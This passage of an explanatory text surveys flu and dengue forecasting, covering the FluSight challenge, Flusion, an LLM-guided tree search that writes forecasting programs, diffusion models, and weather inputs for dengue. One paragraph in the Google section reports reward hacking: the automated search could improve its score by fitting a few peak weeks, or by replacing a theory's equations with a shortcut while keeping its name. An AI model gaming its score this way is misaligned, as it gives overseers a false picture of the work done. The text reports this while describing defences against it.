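A purely dynamic model can still produce that forecast, but the errors compound. A weight of 1.22, as in the five-week flu series, multiplies admissions by 4.9 over eight weeks, while a weight of 1.1 multiplies them by only 2.1. A few weeks of low autumn counts are not enough to tell which weight is right. For a series that tends to return to its average, such as *X* in the invented example, the typical error is 1.00 one period ahead and 2.07 eight periods ahead. Always predicting the average gives a typical error of 2.29, so the last known value helps very little after eight periods. The seasonal benchmark that Wolffram and colleagues used may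 then be the better choice. It takes the values from the same calendar week and its neighbors in past years, so it needs no current data.

A static model can keep producing estimates as long as data on its factors arrive. Its estimates would have been as good in October 2025 as in September, provided that the relation between the factors and flu had not changed. The danger is that nobody can check whether it has changed, because the figures needed to detect an error or refit the weights are missing. Even with official figures available for comparison, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high for two years.

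A lag regression is in between. An analyst who trained it on inputs one week old should not simply feed it inputs eight weeks old, but she can refit it at the longer delay during the gap, using only records from earlier years. The weights on past admissions will shrink, and those on any current inputs, such as searches or wastewater, will probably grow. The earlier years need not include a data shutdown, because she can hide eight weeks of an old season and train on the rest. She can test the refitted model the same way, although a model that did well on hidden weeks from past autumns can still fail if people search differently this year.

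When the figures return, a dynamic model recovers at once, because a single up-to-date count replaces eight weeks of extrapolation. A nowcast takes longer because the six missing weeks were published together, without the usual first release and later additions, so they add nothing reliable to the reporting triangle. With a 15-week window, the analyst has to estimate the ratios from the other nine weeks or include older ones.

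## FluSight: forecasting flu admissions up to three weeks ahead

FluSight is a forecasting challenge that the CDC has run every flu season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu to forecast. The CDC began collecting forecasts for the 2025–26 season eight days after US flu data resumed following the government shutdown. Teams from universities, companies and health departments predict the same numbers on the same day, and the CDC scores the forecasts after the season. This makes FluSight a good place to see how well models can predict the next few weeks of an epidemic, mostly from its own past.

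### Weekly forecasts for every state

For the first seven seasons, teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the figure that Google Flu Trends tried to estimate. COVID-19 made that percentage harder to interpret because it causes the same symptoms. Since 2021–22, teams have forecast new hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, which hospitals report to the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network.

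According to Ray and colleagues, in 2023–24 the CDC released admissions data up to the previous Saturday around noon on Wednesday, and teams had until the end of the day to forecast the current week and the three after it. On Wednesday 29 November 2023, for example, the latest data covered the week ending 25 November, and teams forecast admissions for the weeks ending 2, 9, 16 and 23 December. The "three weeks ahead" forecast was therefore for a week ending four weeks after the latest data.

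The 53 locations are the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. The median and the endpoints of eleven intervals make 23 quantiles for each location and week, so a full set of forecasts for four weeks contains 4,876 numbers.

The CDC combines the submissions into an *ensemble* forecast by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls this ensemble untrained because a team's past accuracy does not affect how much its forecast counts.

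The main score is WIS relative to the persistence baseline, and many models fail to beat it. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Ray and colleagues found that in 2023–24, 11 of the 26 other models that submitted enough forecasts scored worse than the baseline.

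### How Flusion works

A team at the University of Massachusetts and the software company JMP built Flusion, the top model of 2023–24. Their main difficulty was a shortage of data. Hospitals began reporting flu admissions in 2020, but flu nearly vanished during the first two years of the pandemic, so by autumn 2023 the admissions data covered only one ordinary season.

The team therefore added two older series that also measure flu. One is the rate of flu admissions at a selected group of hospitals. The other, called ILI+, is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness multiplied by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for flu, which excludes most patients with other illnesses. Neither series is in the same units as the target, so the team put all three on a common scale by converting admissions to a rate per 100,000 people, taking the fourth root of every series,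 and then centering and scaling each series in each location.

The fourth root makes changes at high and low levels of flu more comparable. Suppose an invented state of 5 million people has 220 admissions, or 4.4 per 100,000. The fourth root of 4.4 is about 1.45. If the model predicts a rise of 0.08 on this scale (ignoring the final scaling), the forecast is 273 admissions, or 24% more. In a quiet week with 10 admissions, the same rise of 0.08 gives about 16, or 57% more. Admissions often grow by a large percentage when they are low, and on the transformed scale the model can learn similar patterns from those weeks and from peak weeks.

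Flusion's main component is a lag regression fitted by gradient boosting. Each training example combines a data series, location, date and forecast horizon, such as the older hospital series in Colorado in week 17 of a season, two weeks ahead. The model predicts the change since the last report from the recent course of that series, the calendar, the location and the horizon. For a horizon of two weeks, that change spans three weeks.

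The program fits a separate set of trees for each of the 23 quantiles by minimizing the quantile score,

$$QS_\tau(q, y) = \tau\,\max(y-q,\,0) + (1-\tau)\,\max(q-y,\,0)$$

where *q* is the forecast of quantile τ and *y* is what happened. For the 90% quantile, a forecast of 300 costs 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the count is 320, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 if it is 280. The cheapest forecast is therefore one that the outcome exceeds about one time in ten. WIS is twice the average of these scores over the 23 quantiles, so the trees learn to minimize nearly the same penalty that FluSight uses to judge them, though on the rescaled data. To steady the results, the program repeats each fit 100 times on a random 70% of the seasons and takes the median.

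In December 2023, the team added a second boosting model that left out the inputs describing the current level of flu, such as the last reported value, but kept the slope and curvature. The team hoped this model would make different errors from the first and forecast better in seasons when flu was unusually high or low.

The third part is an autoregressive model:

$$Z_t = (\alpha_1 Z_{t-1} + \dots + \alpha_8 Z_{t-8}) + (\beta_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{t-8}) + \epsilon_t$$

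$$x_t = \gamma_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + \gamma_8 x_{t-8} + \nu_t$$

*Z* is the rescaled number of admissions and *x* is the Christmas marker, equal to 3 in Christmas week, 2 one week before or after, 1 two weeks before or after, and 0 otherwise. The program iterates both equations to forecast later weeks. All locations share the same 24 weights, because one season of data from one state would be too little to estimate them, but each location has its own amount of random variation.

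The second equation shows the drawback of forecasting a known date. If the last eight values of the marker are all 0, the forecast for the next one is also 0. The model therefore can't account for Christmas until the data include the week two weeks before it, which is too late for the longer forecasts made in early December. The boosting model avoids this problem because its inputs include the number of weeks until Christmas.

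Flusion averages the three parts' forecasts at each quantile. Its relative WIS in the live contest was 0.610, compared with 0.731 for the CDC's ensemble. Its intervals were slightly too wide, since 58% of outcomes fell inside its 50% intervals and 97% inside its 95% intervals. The persistence baseline's 50% intervals contained only 28% of outcomes.

### Extra seasons of training data

After the season, Ray and colleagues scored the system's components separately over the whole season, using only the data available on each forecast date.

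| Model | Series used for training | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts averaged | All three, except the autoregressive part | 0.622 |
| Boosting | All three | 0.625 |
| Boosting without level inputs | All three | 0.698 |
| Boosting, fitted to each state separately | All three | 0.780 |
| Autoregressive model | Admissions only | 0.815 |
| Boosting | Admissions only | 0.857 |
| Persistence baseline | – | 1 |

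Boosting alone did about as well as the full combination, so averaging different kinds of model explains almost none of Flusion's success. The boosting model scored better than the autoregressive model, 0.625 to 0.815 (lower is better), but it had many more seasons to learn from, so this gap does not show that machine learning beats classical time-series methods. When both models had only the target series, for all locations, the autoregressive model was better, 0.815 to 0.857.

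The target series is short, and the trees need more examples than the autoregressive model does. One season from some fifty states can be enough to fit a linear model with 24 weights, but the boosting model has 114 inputs and can combine them in any way the examples seem to support. The states' curves tend to rise and fall together, so they provide much less information than fifty separate seasons would. The trees in the full model used the week of the season more often than any other input. The one ordinary season in the target series, 2022–23, peaked unusually early, so trees trained only on that season would probably predict a downturn too soon. The older series include seasons with early, late and double peaks.

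The model used these older series only in training, to learn what tends to happen after a curve of a given shape. On the day of the forecast, it predicted Ohio's admissions from Ohio's own recent admissions, the calendar and a few fixed facts, as a purely dynamic model would. The team used the older series only up to the 2022–23 season, so they also didn't have to deal with the separate reporting delays and revisions in those series.

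Training on many places also mattered. The boosting models fitted to one state at a time used all three series, but their relative WIS was 0.780, worse than the CDC ensemble's. Data from Texas can improve a model's forecasts for Wyoming because the two states' flu curves have similar shapes once they are put on the same scale.

The team did not train the autoregressive model on all three series, so these tests don't show how much of the gap between 0.625 and 0.815 a simpler model could have closed with the same data. The extra series cut the boosting model's score from 0.857 to 0.625, which is strong evidence that the data are valuable but doesn't tell us much about which method is better when both have plenty of data.

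All these figures also come from one season, and models with similar scores could easily change order in another year. For example, the boosting model did slightly better (0.600) without the team's corrections for changes in testing and reporting, which were meant to make the old series more consistent. Flusion also made a shared mistake in early February 2024, when it forecast that admissions in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan would keep falling after a peak near Christmas. Admissions instead climbed to a second peak in late February or early March. Ray and colleagues add that the model might do worse in a pandemic because it relies on past seasonal flu, and the timing and size of pandemic waves could be unlike anything in the training data.

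### Forecasting doctor visits, then admissions

Another way to handle the short admissions series is to forecast the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, which every state has recorded since 2010, and then convert that forecast into admissions. Wadsworth and Niemi (2024) do this in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy*.

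The first step is a dynamic model, but not an autoregressive one. It fits a whole-season curve to the weeks seen so far:

$$\text{logit}(\pi_{s,w}) = f_s(w) + \gamma_w + \upsilon_{s,w}$$

Here π<sub>s,w</sub> is the expected share of visits in week *w* of season *s*, and *f*<sub>s</sub> is a smooth curve that rises to a peak and falls. In one version, *f*<sub>s</sub> is a bell curve whose two sides can have different slopes. In another, it comes from the standard compartmental model of susceptible, infectious and recovered people. The term γ<sub>w</sub> is the same in every season and corrects the curve where it is regularly wrong, most obviously in the week between Christmas and New Year, when flu-like illness nearly always has a peak of some size. The term υ<sub>s,w</sub> captures deviations specific to a single season. In simulations, including these corrections greatly improved the forecasts.

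The second step is static. In its linear version, it has the form

$$H_{s,w} = a + b \cdot ILI_{s,w} + \text{error}$$

where *H* is the number of admissions and *ILI* is the percentage of visits for flu-like illness in the same week. Suppose *a* is −50 and *b* is 100. A forecast of 3% for flu-like illness then becomes 250 admissions, and 4% becomes 350. Wadsworth and Niemi put many possible values of the first forecast through the second equation, so uncertainty about the number of visits carries over into uncertainty about admissions. Information flows only one way, from the visits model to the admissions model.

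Roy and colleagues proposed the same sequence for pandemic management. The second step has only a few numbers to estimate, so a few seasons of admissions are enough, while the harder task of learning how a season unfolds draws on more than a decade of data. The weak point is the link between the two series, which can change. If COVID-19 adds patients with a cough and fever but no flu, or a severe flu strain sends a larger share of its patients to hospital, the same percentage of visits will correspond to a different number of admissions. The definition of flu-like illness also changed in 2021.

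Wadsworth and Niemi compared their model's 2023–24 forecasts with those of 20 models from the challenge, and only one was more accurate. They fitted each state separately, largely because FluSight gave teams just a few hours between the release of the data and the deadline, so their model could not use information from neighboring states. Its structure is quite different from Flusion's, which makes it more plausible that both models did well because of the longer records.

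### The 2025–26 season

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers forecasts from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. Thirty-four teams submitted 53 models, of which 39 supplied enough forecasts to be ranked. The CDC's ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that did better than the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction. This is hard to do because a model with a good average can still lose to the baseline in a few small states where the counts are noisy.

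The ensemble ranked seventh of 39, a respectable result for a method that treats all entries alike, but lower than its ranks in 2021–22 and 2022–23. A median forecast is hard to beat when the individual models have different weaknesses, but giving every team the same influence holds the ensemble back when several models are clearly better than the rest. Those models are harder to identify before the season than after it, because the best model one year may not be the best the next.

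The ensemble's worst errors came when flu changed quickly. National admissions began to climb in mid-November, peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December, and then fell. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the size of the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January. As in the German hub that Schienle describes, forecasts were least reliable around the peak.

The CDC's published flu forecasts could change a lot in a week. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (CDC, 2026) gave a range of 18,100 to 64,300 admissions for the final week of its forecast. *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (CDC, 2026) gave 7,800 to 43,400. Some decline was to be expected because the second range is for a later week, but the lower end fell by more than half. An official who had seen only the first forecast could reasonably have kept full winter staffing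 into late January.

Dynamic models have trouble forecasting turning points because recent data contain little sign of them. In the last week before a peak, admissions are usually still rising. A model that extrapolates the rise will overshoot, while one built to peak at the usual time will turn down too soon if the season is late. Christmas makes turning points even harder to forecast because people travel, schools close and hospitals may report late in the same two weeks.

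### Google's machine-written models

Google's entry placed first in 2025–26, as Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the CDC published its evaluation. Google Research had been submitting forecasts every week since the challenge opened in November. Its entry is an ensemble of forecasting programs written by an AI system.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes the method, which Google now calls Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A researcher gives the system a forecasting task, past data and a score to improve. A large language model writes a program that makes the forecasts. The system runs and scores the program on the data, then asks the language model to revise it. Good programs become starting points for further revisions, so the attempts form a tree, and the system spends more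 effort on promising branches. Researchers can also start the search from a description of an existing method, or ask the system to combine two methods. According to *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), the tool uses Google's Gemini model and considers thousands of options.

In its first epidemic test, on past COVID-19 admissions, the system produced 14 models that beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble. One of them combined long-run seasonal averages with gradient boosting that learned short-term departures from those averages. But nine of the system's models did worse than the hub's baseline. When a search produces so many candidates, some will do well on old data by luck, just as some of Google Flu Trends' 50 million queries matched past flu seasons by chance. Testing the models on future weeks removes this problem.

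*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for flu, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025–26 season. Nicholas Reich, a co-author, also worked on Flusion. The machine-written models used a range of methods, and their combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for all three diseases. Dorfman and Brenner scale the results so that the CDC's ensemble has a WIS of 1, and on that scale Google's season average was below 1 for each disease. The CDC ensemble is a harder standard than the persistence baseline, which the flu ensemble beats comfortably. RSV was the hardest to forecast because the system had little past data to learn from.

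An automatic search can also find ways to improve its score without improving the forecasts, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this in tests on past data. On the ordinary scale, a few large states in a few peak weeks account for most of the total error, so a program can presumably score well by fitting those weeks and neglecting the rest. They also used a second automated check to judge whether a program actually implemented the epidemiological theory it was supposed to. Without this check, the search could replace the theory's equations with a shortcut that scored better, while keeping the theory's name.

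The search keeps any input that improves the forecasts, whether or not it causes illness. It mainly replaces the slow work of trying out inputs, transformations and methods, which Ray and colleagues did by hand. If the results hold up in further seasons, small health agencies could have good forecasts without a specialist team.

### Pretrained models and images of flu seasons

The short record of flu admissions also makes pretraining attractive. A *time-series foundation model* is a large neural network pretrained on many series from different fields and then applied to a new series with little or no extra training. Epidemic series are often short. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with simpler ones on 40 data sets with as few as 60 observations per series, which gives a network trained on them alone little to learn from.

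*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 neural models that forecast US flu data one to four weeks ahead. The data covered about twenty years of flu-like illness and three seasons of flu admissions in ten federal health regions. The models were tested on later years in the same regions and, separately, on regions left out of their training data. The most accurate model overall was one that Jafari and colleagues had introduced earlier, which combines several pretrained networks and uses a further network trained to merge what they have learned.

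Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks ahead, when the latest values are least useful for predicting the target week. The pretraining data tested were flu admissions, COVID-19 deaths, California road traffic and a general collection of about 100,000 series. Gains were larger when the data resembled flu, and data on related diseases gave the largest. This fits the finding that Flusion owed its lead to older measurements of flu.

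Models adapted from language models did worse than those built for numbers. Some of these methods convert values into a fixed set of symbols, much like words, or rephrase a run of numbers as a prompt. Jafari and colleagues suggest that this loses information about the size and slope of a curve, which matter a great deal over a few weeks. The results help in choosing between types of network, but they don't establish how any of them would rank in FluSight, because the study scored single-number forecasts for regions, while FluSight scores intervals for states.

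Influpaint, by contrast, has competed in the real challenge. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes how it treats a flu season as a picture, in which each column is a week, each row is a location, and the brightness of each point is the number of admissions. The method comes from AI image generators. The program adds random noise to pictures of flu seasons, and a neural network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce pictures of plausible seasons that never happened.

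To make a forecast, the program fixes the observed part of the picture and the network fills in the rest, as image software fills in a damaged photograph. Repeating this produces many possible completions, and their spread gives the prediction intervals. Each completion covers a whole season for the whole country, so it can show a late peak in one state and an early peak in its neighbor. The same procedure can fill gaps in past data without retraining, which would have been useful in autumn 2025.

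Real seasons were again scarce, and the best training set contained 30% surveillance data and 70% epidemics simulated by other models. In live forecasting, Influpaint's relative WIS was 1.10 in 2023–24, worse than persistence, and 0.71 in 2024–25, when its intervals were somewhat too narrow. In a separate retrospective test, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports accuracy close to that of the CDC's ensemble, but the model used the final, revised admissions for the observed weeks, while the teams in the ensemble had only the figures published at the time. McDonald and colleagues found that the same advantage improved COVID-19 scores by up to 10%, so the live results are the better guide, but they differ too much between the two seasons to show yet how good Influpaint is.

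### Staffing, beds and public messages

Health agencies use these forecasts for decisions that do not affect how many people catch flu in the coming weeks. Jafari and colleagues list hospital staffing, bed capacity, and supplies of antiviral drugs and protective equipment. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that England's health agency chose what to forecast that winter by asking hospital operations managers. Their list included admissions with COVID-19, flu and RSV, and cases of norovirus, a stomach bug.

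Hospitals can use the quantiles to decide how many nurses to schedule. Suppose a hospital loses $600 on each unnecessary nurse's shift and pays an extra $2,400 for emergency cover for each missing one. Being a shift short costs four times as much as having one too many, so the hospital should staff for the number of patients that it will exceed only one time in five. This is the 80% quantile, since 2,400 / (2,400 + 600) = 0.8. If the forecast gave only a median and the hospital staffed for it, it would run short in about half of all weeks.

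The forecasts also support messages to the public. On 2 December 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted that national admissions would probably increase, with 14,200 to 53,300 in the week ending 19 December. The ensemble behind that range included 53 forecasts from 43 groups. The upper end of the range is nearly four times the lower end, so the forecast is more useful for advising people to prepare for a rise than for precise planning. The CDC also warned that the forecasts could be less reliable because fewer than 80% of hospitals, nationally and in 33 states, had sent complete reports for the latest week.

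Even an excellent FluSight model would give an official considering a limit on indoor gatherings the same forecast whether or not she imposed it. Flusion uses recent admissions, the calendar and the location. Wadsworth and Niemi's model uses doctor visits, and Influpaint uses admissions from earlier weeks. None of the three has an input for restrictions.

Adding a column for decisions such as school closures to the training table would not solve the problem. In ordinary flu seasons, schools close mainly for the Christmas holidays, when people also travel, visit relatives and put off going to the doctor. A boosting model could use the new column to predict the usual peak and decline, but it would attribute all the effects of the holidays to closed schools. The 2020–21 and 2021–22 seasons have the most evidence of what broad restrictions can do, but Ray and colleagues left them out of Flusion's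 training data because there was so little flu. That was the right choice for forecasting an ordinary winter.

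## Dengue forecasts with and without climate data

FluSight teams forecast at most four weeks past the latest data, and recent admissions and the time of year are enough for a good forecast at that range. Health services in countries with dengue need similar forecasts to staff their clinics for the next month. They also have to order supplies and schedule mosquito control for a season that may be four months or more away, and today's case count is of little use for forecasting that far ahead.

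Weather is the obvious input for the longer forecast because it affects *Aedes* mosquitoes well before anyone falls ill. Rain leaves the standing water they breed in, and temperature affects how long they live and how readily they pass on the virus. A new generation of mosquitoes then has to mature, pick up the virus from an infected person and bite somebody else before a new case reaches a clinic. *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016) reports that monthly cases in Mexico correlated best with humidity one month earlier, rainfall three months earlier and temperature four months earlier. The risk maps needed only a place's long-run climate, but a forecast needs the weather of a particular year, above all its departure from the usual pattern, which past cases already reflect.

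### The endemic–epidemic model

The statistician Leonhard Held and co-authors developed a model that puts both sources of information into one equation:

$$\mu_t = \nu_t + \lambda\, y_{t-1}$$

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the expected number of cases in week *t*, and *y*<sub>t−1</sub> is the number reported the week before. The endemic part, ν<sub>t</sub>, depends on factors such as the season, temperature or rainfall. The epidemic part is last week's cases times a multiplier, λ. The model is static if λ is zero, and it becomes the renewal equation with a single past week if ν is zero. Fuller versions add a term for last week's cases in neighboring districts.

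Suppose the factor-driven part is 20 cases a week and the multiplier is 0.8. The long-run level is the number that reproduces itself, 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. Applying the equation *h* times to a current count *y* gives

$$\lambda^h y + \nu\,\frac{1-\lambda^h}{1-\lambda}$$

The first term is the share of the forecast that comes from current cases, and the second is the share that comes from factors. With 300 cases this week, the forecasts are:

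| Weeks ahead | From current cases | From factors | Forecast | Forecast if the factor-driven part is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 20 | 260 | 270 |
| 4 | 123 | 59 | 182 | 211 |
| 12 | 21 | 93 | 114 | 160 |
| 26 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 150 |

The excess over 100 shrinks by a fifth every week, so half of it is gone in about three weeks. Two thirds of the forecast for a month ahead still comes from the current count, but almost none of the forecast for half a year ahead does. The last column shows that factors matter more the further ahead the forecast is. Raising the factor-driven part from 20 to 30, for example because of a lasting warm spell, adds 4% to next week's forecast but about 50% to the forecast for 26 weeks ahead.

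If the multiplier exceeds 1, cases have no long-run level to return to. With a multiplier of 1.1, the 300 cases become 532 after 4 weeks, 1,369 after 12 and 5,759 after 26. The current count therefore matters at every horizon. Starting from 150 cases instead of 300, for example, lowers the 12-week forecast to 898. Small errors in the multiplier matter even more, since using 1.2 instead of 1.1 raises the 12-week forecast to 3,466.

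No real outbreak grows like this for half a year. The weather turns cooler or drier, people become immune, and the multiplier falls below 1, so modelers often let λ vary too, with the season or temperature. Cases peak around the time the multiplier drops below 1, and this month's cases give little indication of when that will be. A forecast for a whole season depends on factors such as weather, even while past cases are driving the epidemic's growth.

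The model is in practical use. *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* combines it with four others to forecast outbreaks one to three months ahead in Vietnam's Mekong Delta. The ensemble outperformed each of the five models alone, although recent disruptions to the usual seasonal pattern made forecasting harder for all of them.

### Mexico: weather against the calendar

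Johansson, Reich and colleagues tested how much weather data improve dengue forecasts from models that already use past case counts. They used monthly counts from 1985 to 2012 for all of Mexico and for 17 states where dengue is regularly present. They trained the models on the first five years, then refitted them every month from 1990 to 2007 to forecast one to six months ahead. They kept 2008–2012 for a final test. They compared 39 models, from a constant historical average to autoregressive models with temperature, rainfall or humidity.

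The simplest useful forecast was the average for the same calendar month in earlier years. It explained about a quarter of the variation in national cases. The best model that used only weather, with temperature from four months earlier, did not beat it. A model with only last month's cases was much better one month ahead, but at two months it was already worse than the calendar average. The most reliable models across the states used both recent cases and earlier seasons. The best of these can be written as

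$$d_t = \phi\, d_{t-1} + \Phi_1 (d_{t-12} - \phi\, d_{t-13}) + \Phi_2 (d_{t-24} - \phi\, d_{t-25}) + \epsilon_t$$

where *d*<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of this month's cases minus the logarithm of cases in the same month last year. Suppose φ is 0.7 and March had twice as many cases as the previous March. Leaving the brackets aside, the model predicts that April will have about 1.6 times as many as last April. Each bracket measures how far the same month one or two years ago departed from what the month before it had suggested. Both Φ weights were negative in every state, so an unexpected surge in one season lowers the forecast for the next. Immunity after a large outbreak is a plausible reason.

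Adding weather to this kind of model changed its accuracy very little at one to four months ahead. Nine of the 17 best state models for short horizons included a weather variable. But when Johansson and colleagues tested these 17 models on data from 2008–2012, a single model without weather did about equally well at one and two months and was over 4% more accurate, on average, at three to six. Weather clearly improved forecasts in both periods only in Jalisco. In Michoacán, the model with temperature did badly on the 2008–2012 data. Picking the best of 39 models separately for each state seems to have selected some weather variables that matched dengue cases by chance.

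Weather may still be important to dengue. Most of the variation in Mexico's weather is seasonal, and a model that includes cases from the same month last year already accounts for the season. Weather data can improve such a model only through non-seasonal variation, such as an unusually warm autumn, and only if the link between that variation and cases is strong enough to estimate from a couple of decades of data.

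### Rio de Janeiro: eleven methods, one city

Chen and Moraga (2025), in *Assessing dengue forecasting methods*, compared statistical and machine-learning methods on weekly dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro from 2016 to 2023. They trained each model on the latest six years of data and forecast cases 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead, moving the window forward one week at a time until the end of 2023. The average week had about 295 cases and the worst had 3,127. The table gives the average absolute error, in cases, for some of the models.

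| Model and inputs | 1 week | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, cases only | 78 | 175 | 397 |
| SARIMAX, adding same-week weather | 79 | 174 | 408 |
| SARIMAX, adding weather from 1–4 weeks earlier | 82 | 160 | 375 |
| VAR, cases and weather forecast together | 78 | 179 | 392 |
| LSTM, cases only | 86 | 159 | 418 |
| LSTM, adding same-week weather | 71 | 149 | 411 |
| Prophet, cases only | 219 | 271 | 352 |
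| Prophet, adding same-week weather | 200 | 266 | 342 |
| Random forest, cases only | 89 | 199 | 438 |
| Random forest, adding same-week weather | 410 | 425 | 464 |

"Weather" here means temperature and humidity. SARIMAX is an ARIMA model with seasonal terms and outside inputs. A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each series and predicts cases, temperature and humidity from the past values of all three. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series in order and stores information about earlier values. Prophet is a forecasting tool that fits a trend and a yearly cycle.

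Prophet fits the pattern of the endemic–epidemic example. It makes little use of the latest counts, and its one-week error was almost three times that of ARIMA, but at 12 weeks it was the most accurate of the single models. That far ahead, the recent counts that help the other models have lost most of their predictive value, while the yearly cycle is still useful.

Chen and Moraga's error figures only partly support their conclusion that weather clearly improved the SARIMAX model. With same-week weather, the average error was about the same as ARIMA's, and slightly higher for forecasts 8 and 12 weeks ahead. With weather from earlier weeks, it was about 9% lower than ARIMA's at 4 weeks ahead and 5% lower at 12. A benefit from earlier weather is more plausible biologically, because this week's temperature can hardly affect how many people are already ill. Same-week weather reduced the LSTM's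 error at one week ahead by 17%, perhaps because the network used temperature as a marker of the season.

The random forest did very badly when given weather data. Its error was 410 cases a week, more than the average number of cases, and hardly changed between forecasts 1 and 12 weeks ahead. One would expect this of a model that makes almost no use of recent cases, so the random forest may have relied on the weather inputs instead. Random forests did better with climate data in *When climate variables improve the dengue forecasting* (2024), which tested them in three South American cities. Climate data improved the forecasts in Iquitos, Peru, and humidity alone improved them in Barranquilla, Colombia, but neither helped in Natal, Brazil. The results also depended on how many years of data the model was trained on.

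Averaging the Rio forecasts from the LSTM, SARIMAX and a VAR reduced the error at short horizons, to 58 cases at one week, but at 12 weeks the error was 382 cases, worse than Prophet's. These results cover two test years in one city, and small differences between models could easily reverse elsewhere.

### Testing with weather that nobody knew yet

To forecast dengue cases 12 weeks ahead from same-week weather, a model needs the temperature and humidity 12 weeks from now, which a ministry does not have. If a researcher tests the model on old data using the recorded values, the model gets information that no forecaster could have had.

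In the endemic–epidemic example, suppose the factor-driven part is 10 in cool seasons and 30 in hot ones, and the two are equally common. Starting from 300 cases, the outcome after 26 weeks will be about 51 or 150. A model tested with the recorded weather predicts the correct outcome every time, while a forecaster who knows nothing about the coming season predicts 101 and is off by about 50. At four weeks, the outcomes are 152 or 211, and her error is only about 30. Testing with recorded weather therefore overstates a model's accuracy most at long horizons, where weather should matter most. A forecaster could predict the weather first, as with any missing factor, but errors in that prediction would carry over into the case forecast.

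If dengue cases respond to rainfall three months earlier, a forecast up to three months ahead needs only data on rain that has already fallen. A longer forecast also needs future rainfall. Johansson, Reich and colleagues used their weather models to forecast no further ahead than the delay of the weather variable, so there are no results for temperature at five and six months. Their test therefore used only weather that had already been observed, and it is the one in which weather added almost nothing to forecast accuracy.

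The VAR in the Rio comparison also avoids this problem, because it forecasts temperature and humidity itself. Its errors were close to those of ARIMA at every horizon. The SARIMAX results are harder to interpret because Chen and Moraga do not make clear whether they used forecast or recorded weather for future weeks. Even the version with delayed weather needs future values at long horizons. For a forecast 12 weeks ahead, weather from four weeks before the target is still eight weeks in the future. If the test used recorded weather, some of the 5% gain at 12 weeks comes from data that would not have been available when the forecast was made. The same-week version would have used even more of this data, and it still did not beat ARIMA.

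Testing with recorded weather gives a rough upper limit on how much a weather forecast could improve the dengue forecast. If the improvement is small even with recorded weather, there's little point in buying a better seasonal outlook. But it's a mistake to present the score from such a test as the accuracy a ministry can expect.

### Sixteen teams in Iquitos and San Juan

*An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of an open forecasting challenge that US government agencies organized in 2015. Sixteen teams forecast dengue in Iquitos, Peru, and San Juan, Puerto Rico, for eight past seasons. For every four weeks of each season, they gave probabilities for the week of the peak, the number of cases in that week, and the total number of cases in the season. For the last four seasons, the organizers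 released the data only after the teams had fixed their models, and gave them two weeks to make the forecasts.

The teams in the challenge had weather and case data for whole seasons at once, so nothing technical stopped them from using later values. Each team promised that its forecast for a given week would use only data up to that week, and the forecasts are free of later data only to the extent that the teams kept this promise. The challenge used final case counts, so it doesn't show how well the models would perform when cases are reported late.

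Early in the season, many forecasts were worse than assigning the same probability to every possible outcome. They improved as cases came in, partly because the cases already counted ruled out some outcomes. A city with 1,100 cases by week 40, for example, cannot end the season with fewer than 1,000. Seasons with high peaks, which health services most need to know about, were the hardest to forecast.

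Ten teams used climate data. After adjusting for differences between weeks, seasons, cities and targets, their logarithmic scores were on average 0.14 lower than those of the other teams. The score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so their typical probability for the true outcome was about 13% lower. Teams that combined several models scored 1.02 higher, which corresponds to nearly three times the probability. The teams differed in much else besides climate data, so this comparison is weak evidence that climate data make forecasts worse, but better evidence that they gave no great advantage.

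The organizers' baseline, a seasonal ARIMA model with no weather data and only four or five fitted parameters, gave the best-calibrated forecasts and the best forecasts of the peak week. A simple average of all the teams' forecasts and the baseline was the only entry that did better on every target than a forecast giving all outcomes equal probability. The organizers suggest that climate forecasts might help more than past weather data, but add that these bring their own uncertainty and may not improve dengue forecasts.

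### Brazil's season-ahead challenges

Since 2024, a Brazilian project has asked teams to forecast a whole dengue season before it begins. The organizers are Infodengue, an early-warning system, and Mosqlimate, a platform that supplies dengue and climate data. Six teams took part in the first round, launched in June 2024, according to Fiocruz, the public health institute that leads Infodengue with the university FGV. The teams had to forecast two seasons in each of five states, for a total of ten tests.

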